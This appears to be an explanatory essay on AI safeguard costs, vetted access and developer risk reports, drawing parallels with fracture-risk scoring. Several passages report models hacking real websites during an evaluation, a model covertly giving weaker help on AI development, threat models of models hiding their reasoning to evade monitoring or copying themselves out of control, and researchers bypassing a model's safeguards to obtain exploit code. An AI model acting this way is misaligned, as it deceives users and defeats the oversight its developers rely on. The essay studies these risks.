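A single price per mistake, such as $2, is misleading when the mistakes fall on a few people. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of all requests, and all of those come from biologists and security staff who send 1% of requests, it blocks half of what they ask. Some of them will give up on the model, which costs much more than $2. Passing their requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, lowers the cost only if that model is good enough for their work.

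### Vetted access

A developer that knows who is asking can answer a hospital's security team while refusing the same question from a stranger, much as a doctor considers a woman's age as well as her T-score. Vetted-access programmes try to do this.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the largest change so far to the company's programme for security professionals. Since 6 October, teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) lists them as Defense, Red Team and Specialized. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.) Applicants have to show who they are and what they do. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), they accept closer monitoring in return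 for models without their filters. The public still can't use Fable 5.1 for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) or for writing code that exploits a flaw.

OpenAI has its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In May it added a specialised model in limited preview (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, OpenAI, 2026).

Access for biologists has come more slowly. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but still limited biologists and chemists to the company's less capable Opus models. Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants in a programme, run with the US government, that gives life scientists access to Mythos. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers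 their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

These rules favour people at large, well-connected organisations. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working to include others. A biologist who had been refused help with routine tasks for more than a year posted a complaint on OpenAI's forum, titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The post said broad restrictions are worst for scientists in countries such as Brazil, who already have less access to software, computers and laboratory supplies. A scientist without an institutional contract may be just as trustworthy as one who has one, and may need the help more.

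Vetting can also let the wrong people in, because an identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, and a scientist in one of these programmes could have a real degree and laboratory. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case where Anthropic could not tell whether the users' aims were benign. It closed their accounts because they had combined sensitive research with attempts to hide it. Knowing more about the users made that decision easier to defend.

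### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The controls took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

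The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic was relying on those safeguards to make a model with exceptional hacking ability safer for the public. Officials learned of the bypass three days after the release and couldn't know how much else it might allow users to do. If it had given them access to the model's full abilities, the harm from a short suspension would have been small by comparison.

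If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass added almost no marginal risk. Anthropic reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, though it also says that researchers at the US Commerce Department tested its old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

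The restriction was also badly matched to the danger, because an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order even covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users didn't need a bypass. They had no access until the government approved the model's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging, so the episode continued to disrupt users' work after the model returned.

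Critics objected mainly to the lack of rules. The Brennan Center (2026), a US law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, considered it an overreaction to predictable safety concerns. He told Politico that companies faced an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. Two weeks after the ban, the US government pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

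An executive order signed earlier in June had described government testing of frontier models as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created a system of compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, as did Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in October. Their agreement is more significant because these organisations come from different parts of American politics.

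The critics are right that no developer could have predicted the withdrawal, because the government had not said how serious a bypass must be before it would act. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a draft scale that would help. It scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, Amazon's bypass would have scored low on the first measure. A government using such a scale could have asked for a fix and left the models available, though it would have needed a few days of testing to score the bypass.

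### The danger of counting costs

Adding up what safeguards cost could make developers less careful. Blocked customers complain and cancel subscriptions, while most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would never have been customers. A developer can measure refusals to a hundredth of a percent but has to guess at the harm from misuse. In the invented example, lowering the chance that a harmful request leads to disaster from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million means the safeguard is no longer worth the money. Nobody could prove the lower figure wrong, so a company under pressure to please its users would be tempted to choose it. Anthropic was more cautious when it blocked nearly all biology requests on Fable 5, on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic.

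One reply is that wrongly blocking users hurts outsiders too, such as patients waiting for a drug that a biologist could have developed sooner, or people whose data a cybersecurity defender could have protected. A calculation that leaves these people out also discounts harm to others.

Developers will make these trade-offs whether or not they count the downsides, and hidden downsides are harder to challenge. Fable 5's system card disclosed that the model would give less effective help with developing advanced AI without telling the user, so users couldn't tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake. After an outcry, which the software developer Simon Willison followed on his blog, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and agreed to show users each time the model limited its help.

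Measuring the downsides of safeguards can also lead to better ones. Anthropic measured refusals, computing use and weaknesses together, and developed classifiers that did better on all three than its old system. But a developer can't always improve everything at once. When it has to choose, it profits from looser filters while other people bear most of the added risk, which is a good reason to have someone else check its estimate of the harm.

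## Making and checking the risk judgement

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each level of model ability to a set of safeguards. The company now publishes its own judgement of how much risk its models pose with their safeguards in place. This moves the policy from a rule based on scores towards one based on estimated harm. But Anthropic makes the judgement mostly in words rather than numbers, and it sells the models it is judging.

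### What changed in February 2026

Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic had to check whether its safeguards met the required standard, and restrict deployment and further development if they didn't. In the rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with three separate documents or sets of statements:

- Recommendations describe what every leading developer should do at each capability threshold. Anthropic says it can't commit to following them alone.
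- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for the company's own security and safety work. Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade itself on them.
- Risk reports set out how dangerous the company thinks its models are.

Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat, it must state the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits of its models, which a capability threshold leaves out, justify the risk.

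The reports also cover some models that the public can't use, including any that Anthropic runs internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees appoint some of the company's directors.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

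Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of policies like Anthropic's, and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's own. Like the company, he credits the old policy with getting many busy teams to work on filters that were hard to evade. He thinks it did so because its goal was ambitious but achievable.

Karnofsky thought the goals for the next thresholds were not achievable. People understood the old policy to require security that could stop a state's hackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something about as drastic.

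He also thought the promise was distorting the company's measurements. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have harmed the company greatly and, he thought, done little good for the public. He felt heavy pressure to conclude that the models lacked the ability, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A doctor who had to close her practice for a year after recording a T-score of −2.5 would feel similar pressure to record −2.4.

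Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would work as a warning. For a long time, a company may be unable to show that its models are safe while nobody can show that they are dangerous. He expects that a company that paused then would look alarmist and that some competitors would see an opportunity. He would still consider a pause in some circumstances, but he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to promise one.

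### What critics think Anthropic lost

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses nine complaints about the company from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, including the lost promise. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework for complying with the law, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed both changes for flexibility. He pointed to sacrifices it had made for safety, such as its strict biological filters and its support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular.

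Another critic had expected Anthropic to weaken its promises, and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for getting governments to regulate. Karnofsky replies to this kind of complaint that no company was going to pause alone, and that regulators are better off knowing that.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because he expects them to find excuses when they are rushing to release a model. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he wants much better reasons than companies now give, especially when the change affects a decision they are about to make.

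Karnofsky and Mowshowitz both think that commercial pressure can distort a company's reasoning. The company is tempted to misread the score if a threshold is binding, and to excuse the risk if there is no binding threshold. Events since February give each of them some support. In November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Karnofsky says the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown at that point, so the company would have had a much stronger reason not to admit it. But it is unclear whether the admission has changed anything Anthropic does.

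### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is its second, after one in February. It runs to 186 pages and covers the company's models as of 15 July. It deals with three main threats:

- A misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developer's intentions or ordinary ethics, could sabotage safety research, hide weaknesses in code or copy itself out of the company's control.
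- Automated research could speed up AI development so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready for them.
- Someone could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic considers known and novel weapons separately.

Mowshowitz thought it odd to leave out cyberattacks, even if they are less likely to be catastrophic on their own.

Anthropic rates risks at levels such as "very low" and "low". It raised its rating for misalignment risk from very low to low. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes the rating for automated research as still low, but held with noticeably less conviction, because Anthropic's best tests had become too easy to show differences between its models.

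The argument about misalignment has the same structure as a numerical estimate. For each kind of misalignment:

risk = chance that the models have it × harm it would do × share of that harm the safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic adds up this risk for three kinds of misalignment: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. But it argues for each part in words rather than numbers. For example, it considers widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

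Words like these are hard to multiply. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, then 40% of the harm remains, four times as much as if it means 90%. The other two quantities are also uncertain.

Anthropic's individual claims pointed to a "very low" risk of misalignment, but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain of those claims. Such uncertainty can greatly increase a risk estimate. Suppose a company's argument implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, but the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 9,000, and over 90% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

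Some of the claims also depend on one another. Anthropic argues that its models are bad at hiding what they are doing, and concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. A model that could hide its reasoning might also behave well in tests and get past monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have underestimated these covert abilities.

Mowshowitz agreed with the low risk rating but found several of the arguments weak. He doubted that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after trouble at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests.

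The report also covers an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A safety rule that applied only when a company released a model would not cover Model 2, even though a misaligned research model could do most of its damage inside the company.

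### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents a different disclosure as the most serious in the report. Anthropic first released models with stronger filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it published its February report. It now thinks the risk from known weapons was higher than it said then, though still no worse than low.

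No capability test would have revealed this, because a model gets the same score whether or not the company has switched on its filters for contractors. The February risk estimate didn't account for it either, because it was based on the assumption that the filters were working. Contractors are a smaller group than the public and the company knows who they are, which limits the danger. But a developer needs to check regularly that its safeguards are running for every group of users, or its estimate of the remaining risk could be badly wrong.

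The policy requires Anthropic to describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what it had reported. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but now values them because they reveal alarming facts that the company could have withheld.

### METR's review of the February report

METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in both risk reports. In the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. (The security blogger counts the August rating of low as no change, but METR's description suggests that it was a rise.)

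METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

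METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up research before then, and that might be dangerous too.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Anthropic's judgement was therefore probably right, but the company had not shown this in its report, and METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

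### METR's reviews of the August report

METR published two reviews for the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or stop its publication. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

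METR had far more access for its review of the section on automated research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

This access revealed a difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its best estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that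 estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain it was.

METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

Readers cannot fully check METR's conclusion either. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the redacted material in general terms. Mowshowitz (2026) suggested in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the US Congress should subpoena the full report.

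### How risk can be low after a model crosses a threshold

The threshold in METR's conclusion measures how fast AI is improving, while the risk rating concerns how likely the models of July 2026 were to cause a catastrophe. Research can double its pace while the current models are still too weak, too well behaved or too closely watched to do catastrophic harm.

Bone medicine has similar cases. The 50-year-old South African woman with a T-score of −2.5 meets the definition of osteoporosis, but her chance of a major fracture within ten years is only 2.8%. Her doctor can accept both the diagnosis and the low estimate.

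The AI threshold still matters because a faster pace leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a model capable of serious damage was 18 months away at the old pace, and its safeguards would take 12 months to build. If the pace doubles, the model arrives in nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready, unless AI also speeds up the work on them. Current models could pose very little risk throughout this period.

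A developer that estimated only the risk from its current models would therefore miss this problem. Mowshowitz notes that the misalignment section of the August report covers current models, including how they might corrupt their successors, but does not assess the dangers of more capable future models. He would like later reports to do so.

### When an outside review is compulsory

Anthropic has to arrange a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge whether they agree with it. The trust can also request a review, but Mowshowitz says it didn't for the August report. METR's reviews therefore went further than the policy required.

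The next report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's timetable, but it is unclear whether that report will need a full review. The requirement applies when a model crosses the research threshold, and Anthropic holds that the company has met that threshold but Mythos 5.2 has not. Karnofsky concedes that outside review should ideally become compulsory at a lower level of ability. He says Anthropic set the bar high because it had little experience of such reviews and there were few suitable reviewers.

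The rules for a compulsory review are stricter than the terms Jurkovic and colleagues worked under. Reviewers see almost everything, can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and must assess whether its redactions are reasonable. They can publish anything except confidential information. But Anthropic still selects them, with the trust's approval.

### Why a risk report is harder to check than FRAX

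FRAX and a risk report both estimate the chance of harm, but FRAX is much easier to check because anyone can use the calculator. A doctor and an insurer who enter the same details will get the same probability. Researchers can then count how many people with that probability go on to have a fracture.

A risk report is an argument, and two experts can read the same evidence and disagree. Outsiders see only part of that evidence. Even people who agree on a rating may mean different things by it. One reader could take "low" to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million people, and another could take it to mean 1 in 100,000. The first reader is accepting 1,000 expected deaths and the second is accepting 10.

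The incentives also differ. A doctor has little to gain from a low FRAX result, whereas a developer that rates its own model as dangerous might have to delay the release, spend more on safeguards or explain itself to regulators and investors. This doesn't mean Anthropic's ratings are dishonest. The company raised one in August and admitted to an embarrassing failure. But a company can lean towards a low estimate without lying, for example by counting a missing survey answer as a "no" or by describing an estimate close to 2 as "not yet" 2.

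Anthropic's staff are another check. The company shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July, it had promised to share it with all staff with ordinary clearance. It narrowed the group because some of the information was too sensitive, but fewer people can now spot a mistake or a misleading redaction.

### Arguments from marginal risk

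A developer can also defend a release by arguing that its model adds little to the risk that already exists. This may be true of every developer at once. Suppose five companies offer models that would help criminals equally well. If one company withdraws its model, the criminals switch to another and almost as many attacks happen as before. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, even though the criminals would have no such help if all five withdrew.

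Anthropic's policy tries to prevent this argument from hiding the total. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also do the following:

- compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'
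- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe the benefits of continuing
- report what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

When marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

These rules make the argument more visible, but they don't solve the problem of the five companies. If one company stops alone, it loses customers and barely reduces the danger. All five would have to stop or add safeguards together, so Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for outside bodies, including governments, to oversee every leading developer.

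### What governments require

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show they comply by following a code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

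| Rule | Capability threshold | Risk estimate | Disclosure and outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, but each developer sets its own | Yes, and the developer may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable | Reports to the EU's AI Office, usually with outside evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | The developer must describe the thresholds it uses | The developer must assess catastrophic risk, but the law sets no acceptable level | Published framework and risk summaries, with serious incidents reported to the state |
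| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California, with faster reporting of incidents |
| White House accord | None in the commitments announced for December | None in the commitments announced for December | Outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

Of the four, the EU code comes closest to the mixed rule that American doctors use for osteopenia. A developer has to define levels of risk based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one level that its models haven't reached. It also has to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, in numbers or in words, and leave a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. But the code does not set a fixed limit on acceptable risk, like the 20% figure for major fractures that American doctors use with FRAX. Each developer proposes its own limit, which the AI Office can then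 question.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer has to publish its framework, follow it, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that openly reported a high risk and followed its own framework could still release its model.

Holding companies to their published frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic describes the policy behind its risk reports as voluntary and covers legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. Calvin's complaint about the weaker compliance framework therefore matters more, because the law applies to the document with fewer promises.

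New York nearly set a legal limit on risk, though a vague one. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

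The accord could lead to more independent checking of risk estimates. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

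## Where bones and AI models differ

An auditor checking an AI developer's safeguards could borrow a lot from bone medicine, but the two fields differ in at least six ways. Some differences strengthen the case for a fixed cutoff on a score, and others the case for estimating harm.

### No record of catastrophes

Researchers can check FRAX by counting later fractures, but checking an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe this way would take far too long. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 1,000 a year, someone would have to observe about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* contrasts such estimates with flood models, which researchers can test against flood records. Even near misses with AI are poorly documented, and waiting for real disasters would defeat the purpose of estimating their risk.

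This favours a cutoff on a score, but less than it first seems to, because capability thresholds have not been checked against outcomes either. Bone specialists know how often women with a T-score of −2.5 break bones, but nobody knows how often a model that completes a simulated attack leads to a real one. The advantage of a capability threshold is that a developer can apply it without first estimating a probability that nobody can check.

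Other industries have set limits for accidents too rare to count. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says aviation's one-in-a-billion standard came from expert consensus, and calls for a similar public process to set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a damaged reactor core by combining the failure rates of components, many of which they can test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI model has no components that engineers can evaluate separately.

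Unchecked estimates can still help a developer choose between safeguards. Two risk models may give very different figures for yearly damage but still show the same safeguard preventing the most, just as the Nepalese and Singaporean versions of FRAX ranked people almost identically. Common cybercrime also leaves some records, so estimates of fraud are easier to test than estimates of deaths from an engineered disease.

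### Attackers adapt

Attackers change their methods when a developer blocks them, whereas a woman's bones don't respond to the guideline her doctor uses. Touzet and colleagues say this adaptation quickly makes cyber risk models based on past data obsolete. Most current AI risk models describe one likely attack against fixed defences, although real attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

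Even the nuclear industry, which has estimated risks systematically since the 1970s, sometimes leaves out deliberate attacks. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) lists the French limit on core damage in new reactors as 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The limit covers human error, technical failures and outside hazards but excludes malicious acts.

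The share of harm that an AI safeguard prevents can fall within months. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful attempts when a developer releases a model, but only 50% six months later because users have shared ways around it. The harm that gets through has risen fivefold, from 10% of the total to 50%, but the model's capability score hasn't changed. This favours triggering safeguards on estimated harm rather than a capability score, provided the developer keeps updating the estimate. Attackers can also get around a fixed capability cutoff by switching to the most capable model just below it.

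### Who bears the harm

A woman who risks a bone drug's side effects is also the person who might break a hip without it. She can refuse a drug that her doctor recommends, or ask for one when her risk is low. Most people whom an AI-assisted attack would hurt never agreed to the release of the model and may never have used it.

This difference matters more for who sets the trigger than for what the trigger measures. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, of which only $2 million would fall on the developer. The safeguard is well worth having, but the developer would lose $8 million by adding it. The developer could justify leaving it out by setting a high capability threshold or by producing a low estimate of harm.

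*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the US aviation regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Nuclear regulators also set criteria on behalf of people who live near a plant. In the United States, an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from other accidents. Regulators generally treat this limit as about 1 in 2 million per year.

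A limit on each person's risk would not transfer well to AI, because an attack can reach people anywhere. The Dutch limit for people outside a nuclear plant is a 1 in 1 million chance of death per year. Applied to the world's 8 billion people, that limit would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year.

### A disaster could be vast and irreversible

One woman's fracture doesn't make another woman's more likely, so a health service can predict roughly how many fractures thousands of women will have. An AI disaster could hurt thousands of people at once. Suppose one release is certain to cause $1 billion of fraud, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and otherwise does no harm. The expected harm is $1 billion in both cases. But if the true chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the expected harm from the second release is $10 billion, and several years without a disaster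 would not reveal the mistake.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) models catastrophic AI losses by how often events happen and how much damage each does, but warns that every route to extreme harm is hard to foresee. An estimate that leaves out a route will usually be too low. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* thought many current methods in effect give a lower bound. That may be enough for comparing safeguards, but a developer that wants to show a model is safe needs an upper bound.

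Banks have a way of reporting rare losses that an average can hide. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should stay within on, say, 95% of days. It doesn't measure losses on the other 5%, so banks can also calculate the average loss on those worst days. An AI developer could report a similar figure alongside expected harm, though the figure would depend heavily on judgement.

Nuclear regulators set separate criteria for accidents that kill many people. The figures from Gordon and colleagues show how much the criteria vary, and that some are only targets:

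| Country and event | Acceptable chance | How regulators use it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Objective |
| France, core damage in a new reactor | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | Limit |
| United Kingdom, accident that kills 100 people | 1 in 100,000 per site per year, with a target of 1 in 10 million | Guide to decisions |
| Netherlands, accident that kills 100 people | 1 in 10 million per year | Numerical criterion |

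The Dutch figure comes from a formula for accidents that kill more than ten people:

acceptable chance per year = 0.001 ÷ (number of deaths)²

The acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people is 1 in a billion, which is 100 times lower than for an accident that kills 100. Because the death toll is only ten times higher, the rule allows a tenth as many expected deaths from the larger accident.

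AI developers can't simply copy one of these numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. It recommends a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

Touzet and colleagues go further, arguing that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They want safety proofs for these harms but acknowledge that current AI can't supply them. Taken literally, the demand would rule out any model that might contribute to such a harm, and even aviation accepts a small chance of a crash. But they are right that an average is a poor basis for accepting the risk of a catastrophe. A capability score alone is no better, because the worst damage two models could do might differ greatly even if their scores were the same.

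### Tests go out of date

Bone density usually changes slowly, so a scan stays useful for years. AI tests can become obsolete much faster. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, averaged 22.

An AI model's score also depends on how testers run the test. Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attacks in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one. Letting models use ten times as many tokens, the pieces of text they read and write, improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. By contrast, a longer scan doesn't lower a woman's bone density. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix the token budget and software in advance. This would make scores comparable, but a determined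 attacker could still use more tokens than the testers did.

Outdated tests weaken both rules, because estimates of harm also rely on test results. But when a test stops being useful, a developer with a limit on harm can keep the limit, replace the test and estimate the harm again. If the test result is itself the threshold, the developer has to write a new threshold and could choose a looser one.

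### Released weights cannot be recalled

A bone drug corresponds to an AI safeguard, and both are often easy to reverse. A patient can stop taking tablets, and Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filters about two months after releasing the model. The important difference is that a doctor who leaves a woman untreated can prescribe a drug next year, but a developer who has published a model's weights can't add a safeguard to other people's copies. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, remove its safety features and build it into automated tools. Anterola and colleagues' exposure factor for downloadable weights compares yearly harm, so it doesn't reflect the developer's inability to end the release.

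Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and will know for certain in six months. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage, while waiting would cost users $300 million. The expected damage from publishing now is $1 billion, so the developer should wait even though the model is probably harmless.

If the developer offered the model through its own service, it could withdraw access as soon as problems appeared. If that limited the damage from a dangerous model to $500 million, the expected damage would be $50 million, and releasing the model now would be better than waiting. A risk estimate can directly account for whether the weights are downloadable, while a score rule would need a separate, lower cutoff for models whose weights are.

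### What carries over

The best-supported parallel between AI and bone medicine is that the same score can mean different risks in different settings. The risk at a given T-score depends on the patient's age, just as the risk at a given capability result depends on the model's release conditions.

Much of the harm from AI may also come from models below the capability threshold. In Anterola and colleagues' cybercrime estimate, most of the added harm comes from common crimes that take little skill, and a model can help with those without passing a demanding hacking test. But their result rests on assumptions, whereas the NORA researchers counted fractures.

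Fracture risk rises without a natural step, but AI risk may have one. Anterola and colleagues consider the first complete network attack a genuine transition. They also think a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a particular success rate, which someone would have to defend. However, small improvements at each of the attack's 32 steps can produce a sudden rise in complete attacks, and a model that fails every run might succeed with a larger token budget. At least part of the apparent step in risk may come from how testers measure success.

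### The argument from uncertainty

Supporters of simple cutoffs can point out that engineers often have to act without a reliable probability. A common solution is to add a safety factor, so a beam whose heaviest expected load is 10 tonnes might be built to hold 20. Hansson explains in *Safe Design* (2006) that safe design also deals with hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. An AI developer can similarly act well before a model clearly has a dangerous ability, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

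The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, takes this approach furthest. Inspectors certify a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. They don't accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. An AI developer's statement that catastrophe is "very unlikely" would not meet this standard.

US nuclear regulation also uses fixed requirements to deal with uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires successive layers of protection, including safety margins, so that a plant can withstand a failure that its risk assessment missed. The safety margin in the EU code of practice should similarly allow for improvements to a model after testing, tests that understate its ability, and users who get around the safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers often leave this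 margin out.

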